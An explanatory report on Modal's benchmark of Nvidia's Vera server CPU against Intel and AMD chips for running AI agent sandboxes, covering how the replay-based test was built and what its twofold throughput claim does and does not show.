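# Modal's benchmark of Nvidia's Vera server CPU against Intel and AMD chips

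## Modal, its sandboxes and the server chips in question

On 19 October 2026 Modal, a New York cloud company that rents out computing power for AI software, published results from its own test of Vera, Nvidia's server processor. Modal reported that a heavily loaded Vera server completed up to twice as many tasks as a comparable Intel server in the same time. The company plans to keep its Intel and AMD machines and add Vera to its Sandbox service, where AI agents and other programs run code in isolation from one another.

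The plan was at an early stage. Modal had received its first Vera server only the week before, according to EconoTimes' *Modal's Vera Benchmark Leaves Live Agent Performance Untested* (2026), and gave no date for customers to start using the chip.

### The company and what it sells

Modal sells on-demand computing to people who build AI applications. Its founder and chief executive, Erik Bernhardsson, is a Swedish engineer who once worked at Spotify, as Colliander reported in *Ex-Spotify-svensken* (2026). Customers write ordinary code, and Modal finds the machines to run it, starts the program and charges for the time. The company has three product lines. Inference runs trained models to answer requests. Training adjusts models on new data. Sandboxes, the line that Vera would join, gives each program its own isolated computer.

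On 14 October, five days before the Vera announcement, Bernhardsson wrote in *Modal crosses $1B in Annualized Run Rate and raises $750M Series D* (2026) that usage had tripled in five months and that Modal had grown more than 15-fold in a year. The $1 billion is revenue from a recent short period scaled up to twelve months, not a year's actual sales. Investors led by the venture capital firm Accel put in $750 million at a valuation of $15.75 billion. Five months earlier, the valuation had been $4.65 billion, according to Stanciuc's *Modal raises $750M at $15.75bn valuation as run rate tops $1bn* (2026).

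Among the customers Bernhardsson names, Cognition, Ramp, Linear and Hebbia build agents that work in the background on Modal's machines. Runway generates video there, Physical Intelligence and 1X train robots, and the delivery company DoorDash uses the platform to move internal applications from experiment to production. Only some of this work depends on Sandboxes. Linear's users, for example, can hand a software issue to a coding agent, which works on it inside a Modal Sandbox.

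A sandbox is an isolated environment in which a program can run without reaching anyone else's files or processes. With a capital S, the word means Modal's product. Modal's product page, *Sandboxes*, lists a limit of 250 Sandboxes running at once on the entry plan and 10,000 on the next; larger customers negotiate their own limits. A Sandbox starts in under a second, and Modal has tested its scheduling system with more than a million at once. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) covers an account by two Modal engineers, Colin Weld and Connor Adams, of rebuilding the sandbox infrastructure from the ground up to reach that scale.

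Modal draws its computing capacity from 17 clouds, according to the notes to an interview with Modal's Akshat Bubna on the technology podcast Latent Space. Modal intends to work with Nvidia and cloud providers to add more Vera servers, according to EconoTimes' *Modal Plans Nvidia Vera CPUs for AI Sandboxes After Throughput Tests* (2026), so the pace will probably depend in part on how soon other companies have these servers to rent.

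### What the CPU does while an agent works

An AI agent is a program that applies a language model to a goal over many steps. At each step the model proposes an action, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the model. The model and the software run on different chips. A language model produces text by multiplying very large tables of numbers, which suits graphics processing units (GPUs) because they can do thousands of multiplications at once. Compiling a program, searching a folder of files or running a test involves long sequences of instructions with many decisions, where one instruction often depends on the result of the last. This work runs on the central processing unit (CPU), the general-purpose processor in every server. *Vera Delivers the Best of Both Worlds* (Coutand, 2026), a post on Nvidia's blog, describes agents as moving between GPU and CPU throughout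 a task.

One example is a small coding agent from Pydantic, a company that makes tools for Python programmers. The agent must fix a known security flaw in a billing service. It has to copy the service's code from a repository, upgrade one library (httpx, which handles web requests) to a version without the flaw, run the service's automated tests and report which ones fail. It may use only git to copy code, uv to install packages and pytest to run tests.

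When this agent is ready to run the tests, it has already copied the code and changed the version number. The program that controls the model, usually called a harness, now sends the model the job's instructions and all the earlier commands with their output. The model, running on a GPU server, generates a short request, in structured text, to run pytest in the project's folder. That completes the model call, but the tests have not run yet because the model can only produce text.

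The harness then reads the tool call, checks that pytest is on the list of permitted programs, and passes the command to the sandbox. There a CPU starts Python, loads the service and its libraries, and runs the tests. If two tests fail, for example, pytest prints their names and error messages, and the harness adds this output to the record used for the next model call. The model may then request a change to the file where the error arose, followed by another test run. The loop stops when the model generates a final report instead of another command.

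This agent needs no GPU while the tests run, and its sandbox is almost idle while the model generates text. The same alternation occurs with other tools, such as the web browsers and databases that Nvidia lists alongside code interpreters.

A developer can run such an agent on a laptop, as Pydantic's example does at first. But all the commands share the laptop's processor, so running forty test suites at once would overwhelm the machine, and a malicious installation script in a library would run with the developer's own permissions. Pydantic therefore moves the commands to Modal when the same repair has to run across forty services.

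Sandboxes are also used to train models through reinforcement learning. A model makes many attempts at a task, called rollouts, a program scores each one, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. Modal's product page gives an example for code-writing models, in which the program opens a new Sandbox for each rollout, runs the model's Python code with a 30-second limit, awards 1 if the code finishes without an error and 0 otherwise, and then closes the Sandbox. The CPU does the scoring here, and a training run may need thousands of these environments at once.

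### Cores, hosts and two measures of speed

A host is a physical server that runs many sandboxes at once. EconoTimes reports that Modal's hosts can hold hundreds of containers and virtual machines at a time. A container is a lightweight isolated environment that has its own files and libraries but shares the core of the host's operating system with other containers. A virtual machine imitates a complete computer with its own operating system, so it is more strictly isolated but usually uses more memory and takes longer to start.

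A CPU consists of cores, each of which can run a program by itself, so a chip with 88 cores can run 88 programs at once. Many cores can also run more than one stream of instructions at once, sharing their circuits between the streams. Each stream is called a hardware thread. Lockwood, who keeps technical notes on Vera, lists 88 cores and 176 hardware threads, or two per core. A second thread adds less than a second core would because the two threads compete for the same circuits, so treating 176 threads as 176 cores would overstate the chip's capacity.

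Modal charges by the physical core, whereas many clouds sell "vCPUs", virtual processors that usually correspond to one hardware thread each. Modal treats a core as equal to two vCPUs and charges $0.1419 per core per hour, plus $0.0240 per hour for each gibibyte of memory (about a billion bytes). For example, a Sandbox that stays open for one hour and uses an average of a quarter of a core and one gibibyte would cost about six cents (0.25 × $0.1419 for the processor plus $0.0240 for the memory). Modal bills for the amount the customer reserved or the amount the program used, whichever is greater, and the smallest reservation is an eighth of a core. With reservations this small, one host has room for far more sandboxes than it has cores, provided that they do not all become busy at once.

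How well a host copes when many of them do become busy depends on two quantities. Throughput is the number of tasks that the machine completes in a given time. Task time is how long one task takes from start to finish. In a steady state a simple relation connects them:

throughput = tasks in progress ÷ task time

Contention is the slowdown that occurs when programs on one host compete for cores, memory or cache (the small, fast store of data inside the processor). A hypothetical host that works on 100 tasks at once, each taking one minute, has a throughput of 100 tasks per minute. If the operator doubles the load to 200 tasks at once and contention raises the time per task to two minutes, throughput is still 100 per minute and every user waits twice as long. If the time per task rises only to 80 seconds, throughput increases to 150 per minute and users wait a third longer.

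Modal's headline result is a throughput figure. According to Killian (2026), in *Modal Claims NVIDIA Vera CPUs Offer 2X Throughput Over Intel And AMD*, the test counted how many verified tasks a system finished within a fixed period as the number of simultaneous workloads rose. A server with twice the throughput can take on more jobs before they slow each other down, but it does not necessarily finish any one agent's job in half the time. The extra capacity matters a great deal to Modal because its business, according to Killian, depends on packing in as many sandboxes as possible without letting one customer's work disturb another's.

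### Vera, Granite Rapids and Turin

Processors also differ in their instruction set, the set of machine-level commands a chip can carry out. Intel and AMD server chips use x86, which Intel created. The British company Arm develops the other instruction set relevant here, also called Arm, and licenses it to companies that build their own processors, including Nvidia. The same source code often works for both, but a program compiled for x86 will not run directly on an Arm chip. Someone has to recompile it or run it through a translator. Modal's Sandboxes have so far run on x86 machines, so moving them to Vera would involve recompiling or translating software as well as buying new servers.

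Vera is Nvidia's new server CPU. It uses the Arm instruction set and has 88 Olympus cores, which Nvidia designed itself. According to *NVIDIA’s Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026), an analysis for the hardware publication Chips and Cheese, Vera is the first server CPU that Nvidia has built around that core.

Vera is also the first Nvidia CPU to be widely sold as a standalone server chip, meaning one that customers can buy or rent without Nvidia's GPUs attached. OODA Loop's *Nvidia deep dives Vera CPU for AI data centers* reports that Vera's predecessor, Grace, already ran by itself in some data centres, most notably at Meta, but treats Vera as Nvidia's first attempt to become a major supplier of data-centre CPUs. Vera also keeps the older role of hosting GPUs, in Nvidia's Vera Rubin systems. Roach's *Nvidia and Oracle bring Vera CPU instances online in multi-gigawatt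 deployment* (2026) reported that standalone Vera was generally available on Oracle's cloud by 28 October, nine days after Modal's announcement.

Vera's obvious competitors are Intel's Xeon and AMD's EPYC processors. Liang (2026) suggests in *Nvidia's Vera CPU targets go beyond Intel and AMD* that Nvidia may also be targeting the CPUs that Amazon and Google design for their own clouds, but discussion of Modal's test has centred on Intel's and AMD's x86 chips.

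Granite Rapids is Intel's name for a generation of its x86 Xeon 6 server chips. The models differ considerably in size, and one of the largest, the Xeon 6980P, has 128 cores. Modal's twofold figure refers to a machine with Granite Rapids processors.

Turin is AMD's EPYC generation built on its Zen 5 core design, also x86. The EPYC 9575F, one of these chips, has 64 cores that run at up to 5 gigahertz, according to Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s Vera CPU With 88 Olympus “Arm” Cores Outperforms AMD EPYC*. A chip with half as many cores as Intel's 128-core model can still be better for some work because each core may be faster, so comparisons per core and per server can give different results. Turin is relevant because Modal already runs AMD processors and press coverage included AMD in the comparison. Tom's Hardware's *Modal taps Nvidia Vera CPUs after firm's internal tests show 2x throughput*, citing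 a Reuters report, said Vera delivered twice the throughput of Modal's existing AMD and Intel processors, a broader comparison than the one with Granite Rapids.

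## What AI agents ask of a server's CPU

A useful test of these chips has to imitate the load agents create. Each sandbox alternates between being nearly idle and doing short bursts of work, so the demand on a host's CPU depends on how many sandboxes are busy at once.

### Long waits and short bursts

In *AgentCgroup*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2026) recorded 144 runs of the coding agent Claude Code on software-repair tasks. Each run had its own container on a 24-core desktop, and they sampled CPU and memory use every second. Some runs used the model Claude Haiku 4.5 over the internet, and the rest used GLM-4.7-Flash on a local GPU. On average, an agent used 13.2% of one core with Haiku and 7.6% with GLM. Peak use was more than 1.75 cores, and bursts typically lasted a second or two.

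Much of this work came from test suites, which took 73% of the Haiku agent's time in shell commands and 45% of the GLM agent's. Package installation took about a tenth. Searching files and running git commands needed few resources. The length of a run was hard to predict because the model wrote a different solution on each attempt. Three attempts at the same task took 402, 222 and 259 seconds.

Modal reports similar swings on its own machines. One workload's CPU use can rise to ten times its baseline while it installs software, according to EconoTimes. Amazon's figures also fit the pattern. *Sandman* (Yan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the service Amazon built to run sandboxes for training coding agents. In the sampled runs, sandboxes spent 74–91% of their time waiting for the model's next action. In a separate sample of 198 sandboxes, average CPU use was 10.5% of what users had requested.

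### Why operators overcommit a host

An operator that reserved enough CPU for every sandbox's peak would pay for cores that sit idle most of the time. The usual alternative is to overcommit the host by placing more sandboxes on it than it could serve if they all peaked at once.

A hypothetical host with 400 sandboxes shows why this normally works. Each sandbox uses 0.1 core at rest and 1 core during a spike, and spikes fill 5% of its time. The average demand is then

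400 × (0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 1) = 58 cores

If the spikes are independent, about 20 sandboxes are in a spike at any moment. That number varies, but not by much, because some sandboxes finish their spikes as others begin. The standard deviation of total demand, a measure of its typical distance from the average, is

0.9 × √(400 × 0.05 × 0.95) ≈ 4 cores

The 0.9 is the extra demand from one spike. Total demand would therefore rarely exceed 70 cores, and a chip with 88 cores could run all 400 sandboxes comfortably. If each sandbox had a whole core reserved for it, the same chip would hold only 88 and be about 85% idle.

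The calculation fails when the spikes are not independent. If all 400 sandboxes start installing software at the same moment, they need 400 cores. An 88-core host can give each about 0.22 of a core (ignoring the modest gain from second hardware threads), so an installation that normally takes ten seconds takes about 45. As few as 54 simultaneous spikes are enough to use up all 88 cores.

Modal's terms for customers assume overcommitment. According to Modal's *Configuring CPU, memory, and disk*, a Sandbox reserves an eighth of a core by default, but the host throttles it only above 16.125 cores. Between those two figures, the Sandbox can use any spare CPU on the host. Modal's *Sandbox resources and pricing* advises customers to reserve about as much CPU as their program typically needs, between the 50th and 75th percentile of its observed use, and to rely on bursting for occasional peaks.

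A customer can therefore receive everything Modal guarantees and still wait much longer than usual. In the example, the installation gets 0.22 of a core, well above the guaranteed 0.125, yet takes more than four times as long. A neighbour's heavy build is enough to cause the delay, even if the customer's code hasn't changed. Contention can also cause a correct program to be scored as a failure. In the training example on Modal's product page, a program scores 0 if it runs for more than 30 seconds. A correct program that needs seven seconds on a free core would exceed that limit on the fully loaded host.

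Overloading can also reduce the host's total output. When active processes outnumber cores, the operating system has to keep switching between them, which takes processor time. Raj, Kundu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, name this overhead as one reason that adding parallel work eventually stops helping.

Memory sets a harder limit than CPU. *VenusRL* (2026), a paper on a system for training agents, points out that a shortage of processor time slows programs down, but a host out of memory cannot accept another sandbox. On the 128-gigabyte machine Zheng and colleagues used, reserving each agent's peak memory would leave room for only 32 to 64 agents, which together would need less than 36% of the CPU. One of Amazon's server types has enough CPU for 46 standard sandboxes but enough memory for only 21.

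Higher throughput would therefore let Modal place more jobs on a host only where CPU contention, not memory, limits the number. Operators can also ease the memory limit, since most sandboxes use far less than their peak memory most of the time. InfoQ (2026) covers a demonstration by the engineer Huici in which idle virtual machines go to sleep, keep almost nothing in memory and resume where they left off. In Huici's typical case, perhaps 20 of 1,000 users were active at any moment.

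Some operators do not overcommit. Amazon's service reserves the full CPU and memory request for the whole life of each sandbox. Yan and colleagues put the cost of sandboxes in three of their training campaigns at 1.7–4.0% of the GPU cost, so idle cores add little to the total. Nvidia likewise describes large training systems in which each environment often has its own CPU core. Modal sells sandboxes, so it has more to gain from using idle CPU time.

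### How a session divides between model and CPU

A faster CPU shortens only the part of a session that runs on the CPU. Published estimates of how long that part takes differ widely. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) compares model time with tool time across several agent benchmarks, while Zheng and colleagues also count the time it takes to start the container and the agent. Raj and colleagues, of Georgia Tech and Intel, measured five kinds of agent on two computers with different GPUs.

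| Study | Agent | Share of session time in tools |
|---|---|---|
| *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* | Several benchmarks | 2–29% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding agent, start-up counted | 13–24% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Coding agent, start-up excluded | 20% with Haiku, 35% with GLM |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding agent, slower GPU | 25–38% |
| Raj and colleagues | Coding agent, faster GPU | Up to 65% |
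| Raj and colleagues | Chemistry agent, large molecules | 85–88% |

Much of the spread comes from the kind of work the agent does. The chemistry agent computes the three-dimensional shapes of molecules on the CPU, which can take far longer than the model's part. In *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026), tool time was most noticeable in GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants, and in Terminal-Bench, the set of command-line tasks Modal took its test from.

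Zheng and colleagues found that start-up took 31–48% of the whole run. Start-up and tool time, which make up the CPU side, together took 55–60%. That total is limited evidence about processors in general, because most of the start-up time went into one file-preparation step in Podman, the container software the researchers used. The step took longer with larger container images, and an operator with a different container system might avoid most of that time.

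The tools' share of a session's time also depends on the model's speed. In a hypothetical session with 80 seconds of model time and 20 seconds of tool time, a GPU system twice as fast would cut model time to 40 seconds and raise the tools' share from 20% to 33%, although the CPU would do the same work. Doubling the CPU's speed in the original session would save 10 seconds out of 100. Raj and colleagues attribute the higher share on their second computer to its faster GPU system. But that computer also had a different CPU, so the comparison does not isolate the GPU's effect, and Intel has an interest in showing that CPUs matter.

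Nvidia, which has its own chip to sell, collected telemetry from a far larger sample of 163,594 agent sessions. More than 97% of them followed a course unlike any other session's. A session was usually a long chain of steps, each dependent on the one before, with occasional bursts in which an agent started several tools or helper agents at once. In a 33-minute Claude Code session that Nvidia illustrates, the main agent spent most of the time working through such a chain.

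Nvidia concludes from this that operators should buy one type of CPU with fast individual cores, since work that varies so much is hard to match with several specialised chips. The telemetry supports the case for fast cores better than the case for a single type of CPU. Each program in a long chain benefits from a fast core, but the chain also includes the model's own reasoning, which runs on GPUs, and Nvidia gives no figure for how the time divides between CPU and GPU work. The 97% figure is also weaker evidence of variety than it seems, because almost any two sessions will differ if described in enough detail.

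The load on a shared host depends on how many agents it runs as well as how each one spends its time. An agent that spends 90% of its time on model calls and the rest running commands gains little from a faster CPU, but 400 such agents have about 40 commands running at any moment on average. The host's operator may therefore care a lot about throughput even where each user would hardly notice a faster chip.

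### Rollouts that start together

The assumption that spikes are independent is weakest in reinforcement learning. The rollouts for a batch of tasks need their sandboxes at about the same time, and many use the same container image and begin with similar commands. Total execution is the number of tasks times the attempts per task times the steps in each attempt (Catanzaro, 2026, *Behind the scenes of Modal sandboxes*).

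Amazon's records show how unevenly requests for new sandboxes can arrive. One training run started 64 attempts within a second. When two runs began together, requests reached 132 in one second, compared with an average of 1.8 per second over the whole campaign.

Gao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *RollArt*, measured how this affects a training step. The researchers, from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology and Alibaba, trained a small model on software-repair tasks with 32 GPUs. A successful step took 366 seconds on average. Generating text took 54% of that time, updating the model 23% and starting the environments 15%. In steps where some environments timed out, the average rose to 513 seconds, and start-up took 78% of the rollout phase. On Alibaba's production system, such failures occurred about once every ten steps.

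Gao and colleagues trace the slow starts to two kinds of congestion. Many hosts download large container images over the same network, and on each host, launching many containers uses up processor time and disk capacity. If the training software handles attempts in batches, a few slow environments can delay all the others, because every attempt has to wait for the slowest one before the model can take the next step. This added as much as 21.3% to the rollout time.

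GPUs are the most expensive part of such a system, and they may sit idle in the meantime. EconoTimes reports that Modal wants faster CPUs partly for this reason, but any reduction in GPU idle time is so far a projection.

A better CPU may remove less of the waiting than expected. In *TIDE* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on mathematics and database-query tasks, idle and inefficient GPU time made up 17–40% of the GPU hours in each step. This happened because GPUs that had finished short answers waited for those still working on the longest ones, and faster sandbox processors would not shorten that wait.

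In three training campaigns at Amazon, Yan and colleagues found that the GPUs that update the model spent 65–78% of each step waiting for data. They separated some of the causes by identifying which attempt ended each wait and what that attempt had been doing. Getting a sandbox for the agent accounted for at most 0.9% of step time. Running the tests that score an attempt accounted for 8–11% when there was one test suite and 38% when there were two. These tests run on the CPU and Vera might speed them up, so the possible gain depends heavily on how much testing the training job requires. Amazon's system also keeps updating the model from finished attempts while others are still running, which hides part of the delay.

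### The scale at Modal

Training jobs like these are the main reason Modal rebuilt its system. Weld and Adams write in *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds* that Modal runs millions of sandboxes a day and, before the change, supported up to 50,000 at once per customer. Some customers want to create hundreds of thousands at the start of a rollout. Catanzaro, whose firm Amplify Partners has invested in Modal, wrote in April 2026 that one major AI lab was already running about 100,000 at once and aimed for a million.

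Weld and Adams created a million sandboxes in under a minute in their demonstration, or more than 16,000 per second. They note that a million sandboxes need "many tens of thousands" of machines. Even with 20,000 machines, each would run only 50 sandboxes, far fewer than the hundreds that Modal says its hosts can run. Those machines are probably smaller on average, since Modal rents capacity from many clouds.

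Half of the sandboxes in the test were ready in less than half a second, but some took considerably longer. Weld and Adams attribute much of the delay to contention on machines where many sandboxes started at once. The problem was worse in an earlier version of the new system, where some containers took tens of seconds to start. Containers arrived on a machine so quickly that they queued for a single lock in the Linux kernel, which lets only one of them change the network settings at a time. Modal had to redesign its network set-up to shorten the queue. Faster cores might have reduced the time each container held the lock, but the containers would still have had to take turns.

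## How Modal built its test

Modal's results for Vera exclude start-up delays like these because the company designed its test to measure only the CPU's share of an agent's work. The test, Agentless Agent Bench, takes 50 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a public benchmark for AI agents. Without using an AI model, the server runs each task's stored correct solution, known as the oracle solution, and then a verifier script that checks the outcome. Modal ran everything in pre-warmed Docker containers and removed all network calls, EconoTimes reports.

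These choices make the test easier to repeat, and they tie its results more closely to the processor. They also remove much of what makes a live agent's work slow and unpredictable.

### Terminal-Bench and its stored solutions

Terminal-Bench measures how well AI agents complete complex tasks in a terminal, a window where a user controls a computer by typing commands. Terminals suit agents because language models work best with text.

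According to the research group Epoch AI, each task is a folder containing an instruction, a Docker environment and a test script. Docker is software for building and running containers, and the environment gives every agent the same starting files and programs. The agent reads the instruction and works in the container until it considers the task finished. The test script then checks what the agent has left there. Epoch AI notes that tasks in the benchmark's first version also came with a human-checked solution, written as a shell script, which is a file of terminal commands.

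One early task is to write a file describing two peaks in a set of measurements, giving the position, width, height and offset of each. An agent has to work out the data format, choose a suitable curve, fit it and correct any mistakes. The oracle solution already contains the finished commands. When a server replays it, the CPU reads the data, fits the curves and writes the file, and the verifier then checks the numbers.

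Terminal-Bench's reviewers also replay oracle solutions to check that tasks work, and Modal turned this check into a workload for comparing processors. For version 3.0, the reviewers tried each task with a leading AI agent and with an agent that attempts to cheat as well, according to Terminal-Bench. Modal had already supported the same project's Terminal-Bench Challenges, three much longer tasks that Terminal-Bench (2026) released in June.

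Modal's 50 tasks include compilation, file searches, Git operations and device emulation, according to Killian. These make different demands on a processor, so it can be good at one and ordinary at another. Compilation, which translates source code into machine instructions, usually keeps a core busy with calculation. File searches and Git operations, which copy and compare versions of code, spend more time opening and reading many small files. In device emulation, a program imitates the hardware of another machine, so the CPU may execute several instructions for each one it imitates.

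The choice of tasks could therefore affect the result, but EconoTimes did not report how Modal chose them or which version of Terminal-Bench it used. Version 2.0 had 89 tasks, and Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0* lists 74 for version 3.0 and 66 for version 4.0. Whichever of these Modal used, it left out at least 16 tasks. Some tasks may have depended on programs that exist only for x86, which Vera could run only through a translator. Leaving those out would be reasonable in a test of processors, but it would bias the selection towards software that already works well on Arm.

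### Replay instead of a live agent

A live model would have made the servers hard to compare, because its run times can vary widely between attempts. Zheng and colleagues timed three attempts at one task and found a standard deviation of about 95 seconds, a third of the average time. With that much variation, each server would have to run the task more than 80 times for a 10% difference between two servers to be twice its standard error. Three attempts give a poor estimate of the spread, but even half that spread would require about 20 runs per server. If replays of a stored solution varied by only 2% (a hypothetical figure), one run per server would be enough. Replays also need no GPU or paid model calls.

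Results from stored solutions still vary a little. Terminal-Bench's version-numbering rules include a category for fixes to "oracle flakiness", meaning correct solutions that pass on some runs and fail on others.

A replay mainly leaves out the time a live agent spends waiting for its model. An oracle solution runs its commands one after another, so its container is busy nearly all the time. If live agents run commands for a tenth of each session, 40 replayed tasks load the processor about as heavily as 400 live agents. A server that can run 40 replays might still not have enough memory for 400 agents, because the 360 idle sandboxes would need memory too.

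Replays also put a steadier load on the server than independent agents would. With 40 replays in progress, 40 containers are busy, whereas the number busy with 400 independent agents would typically vary between about 34 and 46, and could jump much higher if many agents began the same step together. A server that slows down sharply above 45 busy containers would look fine in the replay but cause occasional delays in practice.

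Oracle solutions also skip some of the work that agents do. The person who wrote the script knew the answer, so the script should rarely need to search for the right file, try a faulty change or run the same tests repeatedly. Running test suites took most of the command time for one of the agents that Zheng and colleagues recorded. The verifiers in Modal's benchmark run test code too, but usually only once per task, so the share of time spent on testing may differ from that in a real session.

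### Warm containers and no network

*Agentless Agent Bench* starts timing only after its containers are ready. *Unpacking sandbox startup latency* describes the steps that normally come before that on Modal's system. After a customer requests a Sandbox, Modal assigns it to a server, which sets aside CPU and memory and prepares the container. The container then starts its first program and connects to the network and any stored files. The customer can run commands only after these steps, and their own software may still need time to load.

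Much of a container's start-up time depends on the scheduler, the network and the disks, so including it would have made the CPUs harder to compare. But start-up also uses processor time, and it strains a host most when hundreds of training sandboxes arrive together. Vera might shorten start-up, or its cores might spend that time waiting in the same queues as any other chip's. Warm containers may also still have recently used files in memory, which saves the CPU from waiting for the disk.

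Removing the network also avoids delays and failures unrelated to the server under test. A download can take two seconds on one run and ten on the next, and a hundred containers that request the same package at once may run into a website's limits. Online libraries also move or change, so a stored solution that worked when it was written may fail a year later. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* gives such changes as one of three reasons why tasks in version 2.0 needed repair.

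Version 3.0 of Terminal-Bench allows agents full internet access, so cutting the connection is a considerable departure if Modal used that version or a later one. It also affects software installation, which is Modal's example of a sudden spike. An installation first downloads a package, then unpacks it, writes its files and sometimes compiles part of it. Modal may have stored the packages in the container and installed them during the test, which would leave out only the download. Or it may have installed them in advance, which would also leave out the CPU work, including some of the heaviest bursts that Modal's hosts have to handle. EconoTimes' accounts are consistent with either method.

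### Task time and throughput

Modal took two kinds of measurement. First, it timed tasks running one at a time on an otherwise idle server, which shows how fast a core can be when it has the chip's shared cache and memory connections to itself. Second, it ran more and more tasks at once and counted how many verified tasks the server completed in a fixed period. The headline figure comes from this throughput count.

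The two measurements can lead to different conclusions. Suppose two servers each finish a task in 50 seconds when it runs alone. With 100 tasks in progress, each task still takes 50 seconds on server A, but contention on server B raises the time to 100 seconds. Server A then completes 120 tasks per minute and server B completes 60, even though they performed the same in the one-at-a-time test.

An operator can also compare the servers at equal task times. If server B can finish tasks in 50 seconds only when it runs no more than 50 at once, it again completes 60 per minute, half of server A's total. Users of both servers now wait equally long, but server A serves twice as many of them at once. This comparison is closer to Modal's purpose. EconoTimes reports that the company argues higher throughput could let it fit more jobs on a host without lengthening task times.

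Modal counted only verified tasks, so a server could not score well by failing quickly. The check is particularly useful when comparing Arm with x86, because a program compiled for a different instruction set might crash or produce a wrong answer.

The count still has two weaknesses. It gives a brief Git operation the same weight as a long compilation, so the mix of tasks that finish can affect the total. It may also leave out tasks still running when the test ends. In a hypothetical ten-minute test, a nine-minute compilation counts as one task. If contention stretches it to eleven minutes, it counts as zero, even though the server has done most of the work. A longer test reduces this effect because unfinished tasks make up a smaller share of the work.

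### How resource limits change the outcome

A task can also fail verification because its container ran short of memory or time. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) measured how much such limits affect AI agents' success on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The success rate differed by 6 percentage points between the set-ups with the most and the least resources. If resources made no difference, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time (p < 0.01). Six points is about five of the benchmark's 89 tasks, and more than the few points that often separate the top models on its leaderboard.

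Anthropic ran these evaluations on Google's cloud, according to ZenML's *LLMOps database*, a collection of case studies on running language models. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of CPU and memory for each task, and Anthropic's system treated that amount as both a guarantee and a hard limit, which left no reserve for short spikes. If a program briefly needs more memory than the limit allows, the operating system may kill it, even if it would have produced the right answer. If it needs more CPU time, it slows down and may miss a deadline.

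Tight limits also caused trouble for correct solutions. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks, and according to Snorkel AI, some of these tasks had resource budgets too small for valid solutions to finish. After all 28 were fixed, agents' scores rose by up to 12 percentage points, but their ranking hardly changed. Terminal-Bench's maintainers later used Anthropic's method to set new limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than necessary, then looked for a setting that didn't affect the scores. Every task in that version gives the agent eight hours.

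Benchmark designers want this reserve because they are trying to measure the model. Modal wanted to measure what happens to a server as the reserve runs out, which includes the effect that Anthropic calls noise. The size of the effect may also differ, because a live agent with more memory can try a more demanding approach, while a stored solution always uses the same one.

Modal's choice of time limits could exaggerate a small difference between processors. Suppose that under heavy load one server needs 58 seconds per task and another needs 62. Without a time limit, their throughput differs by about 7%. With a limit of 60 seconds, the first server finishes every task in time and the second finishes none. Real task times vary, so the drop would be less abrupt, but the number of verified tasks could still fall much faster than the server's speed. EconoTimes' reports don't give Modal's time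 limits or the number of failed tasks, so it is unclear how much, if at all, this affected the results.

### Docker and the isolation Modal sells

Ordinary Docker containers on the same machine share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system. Programs in the containers use system calls to have the kernel open files, start other programs or send data. A malicious program that exploits a flaw in the kernel may be able to escape from its container and reach other customers' data.

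Partly for this reason, Modal used gVisor instead of regular containers (Modal, 2024). gVisor intercepts a program's system calls and handles many of them itself, so the program has less direct contact with the host's kernel. *New Kids* (2026), a study of cloud platforms that start programs on demand, describes this as trading performance for stronger isolation. In its *Product updates*, Modal also announced Sandboxes that run as virtual machines. These add other overhead, such as a second layer of memory management.

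How much gVisor slows a task depends largely on how many system calls the task makes. A long calculation makes few and may run at nearly full speed, while a file search makes many and is likely to slow down more. In production, gVisor would slow both servers, but it could still change the ratio between their speeds. For example, if a task took 10 seconds on one server and 5 on the other in plain Docker, and gVisor added 5 seconds to both, the times would become 15 and 10, and a twofold advantage would shrink to 1.5. If the faster server also handled the extra work twice as fast, the times would become 15 and 7.5, and the advantage would stay twofold. It could even grow if the slower server handled system calls especially badly.

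Modal probably used Docker's standard way of running containers, since EconoTimes mentions only Docker. But Docker can also run containers with gVisor, so the type of isolation is uncertain. DeepInfra, another cloud company that tested Vera, made this clear in its own test by reporting separate results for ordinary containers and small virtual machines.

### What an outsider would need to repeat it

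Modal described the test in a 19 October blog post that Coutand links to from Nvidia's site. EconoTimes' two reports on the announcement mention no public release of the test's code, the list of 50 tasks or the data from individual runs. An engineer can download Terminal-Bench and replay its stored solutions on any server. To reproduce Modal's figures, they would also need the list of tasks, the scripts edited to remove network calls, the container images for both instruction sets, the limits on each container and the length of the counting period.

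## What the test found, and against which machines

Modal's Vera machine completed up to twice as many verified tasks as an equivalent machine with Intel's Granite Rapids processors when many tasks ran at once. Individual tasks took about the same time on Vera, or sometimes less, according to EconoTimes. When each task had the machine to itself, Vera's lead was smaller and inconsistent, so Vera may have been no faster on some tasks.

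Modal obtained these results from replayed tasks, not customers' work. On Nvidia's blog, Coutand lists them among "production-style tests" and calls the measure sandbox throughput. That description is generous, because the test ran in Docker containers without a network connection.

### How the lead grows with load

Coutand writes that Vera's lead grew as the load increased. Killian reproduces a Modal chart of task completion under contention, but EconoTimes and Coutand give only the maximum lead. From their accounts, the lead starts small, widens as tasks compete for the processor and reaches a factor of two somewhere under heavy load. Many curves fit that description, and the table shows one for two hypothetical servers.

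| Tasks in progress | Server A | Server B | A's lead in throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 45 seconds per task, 67 tasks per minute | 50 seconds per task, 60 per minute | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 50 seconds per task, 120 per minute | 75 seconds per task, 80 per minute | 1.5 times |
| 200 | 100 seconds per task, 120 per minute | 200 seconds per task, 60 per minute | 2 times |

It would be accurate to say that server A has "up to twice the throughput" of server B, but an operator that kept 50 tasks in progress would gain only 11%. Few operators would run server B with 200 tasks, because it completes fewer per minute than with 100 and each one takes much longer. When each server runs at its best load, A's throughput is 1.5 times B's. The rest of the twofold difference arises because B's throughput falls when it is overloaded.

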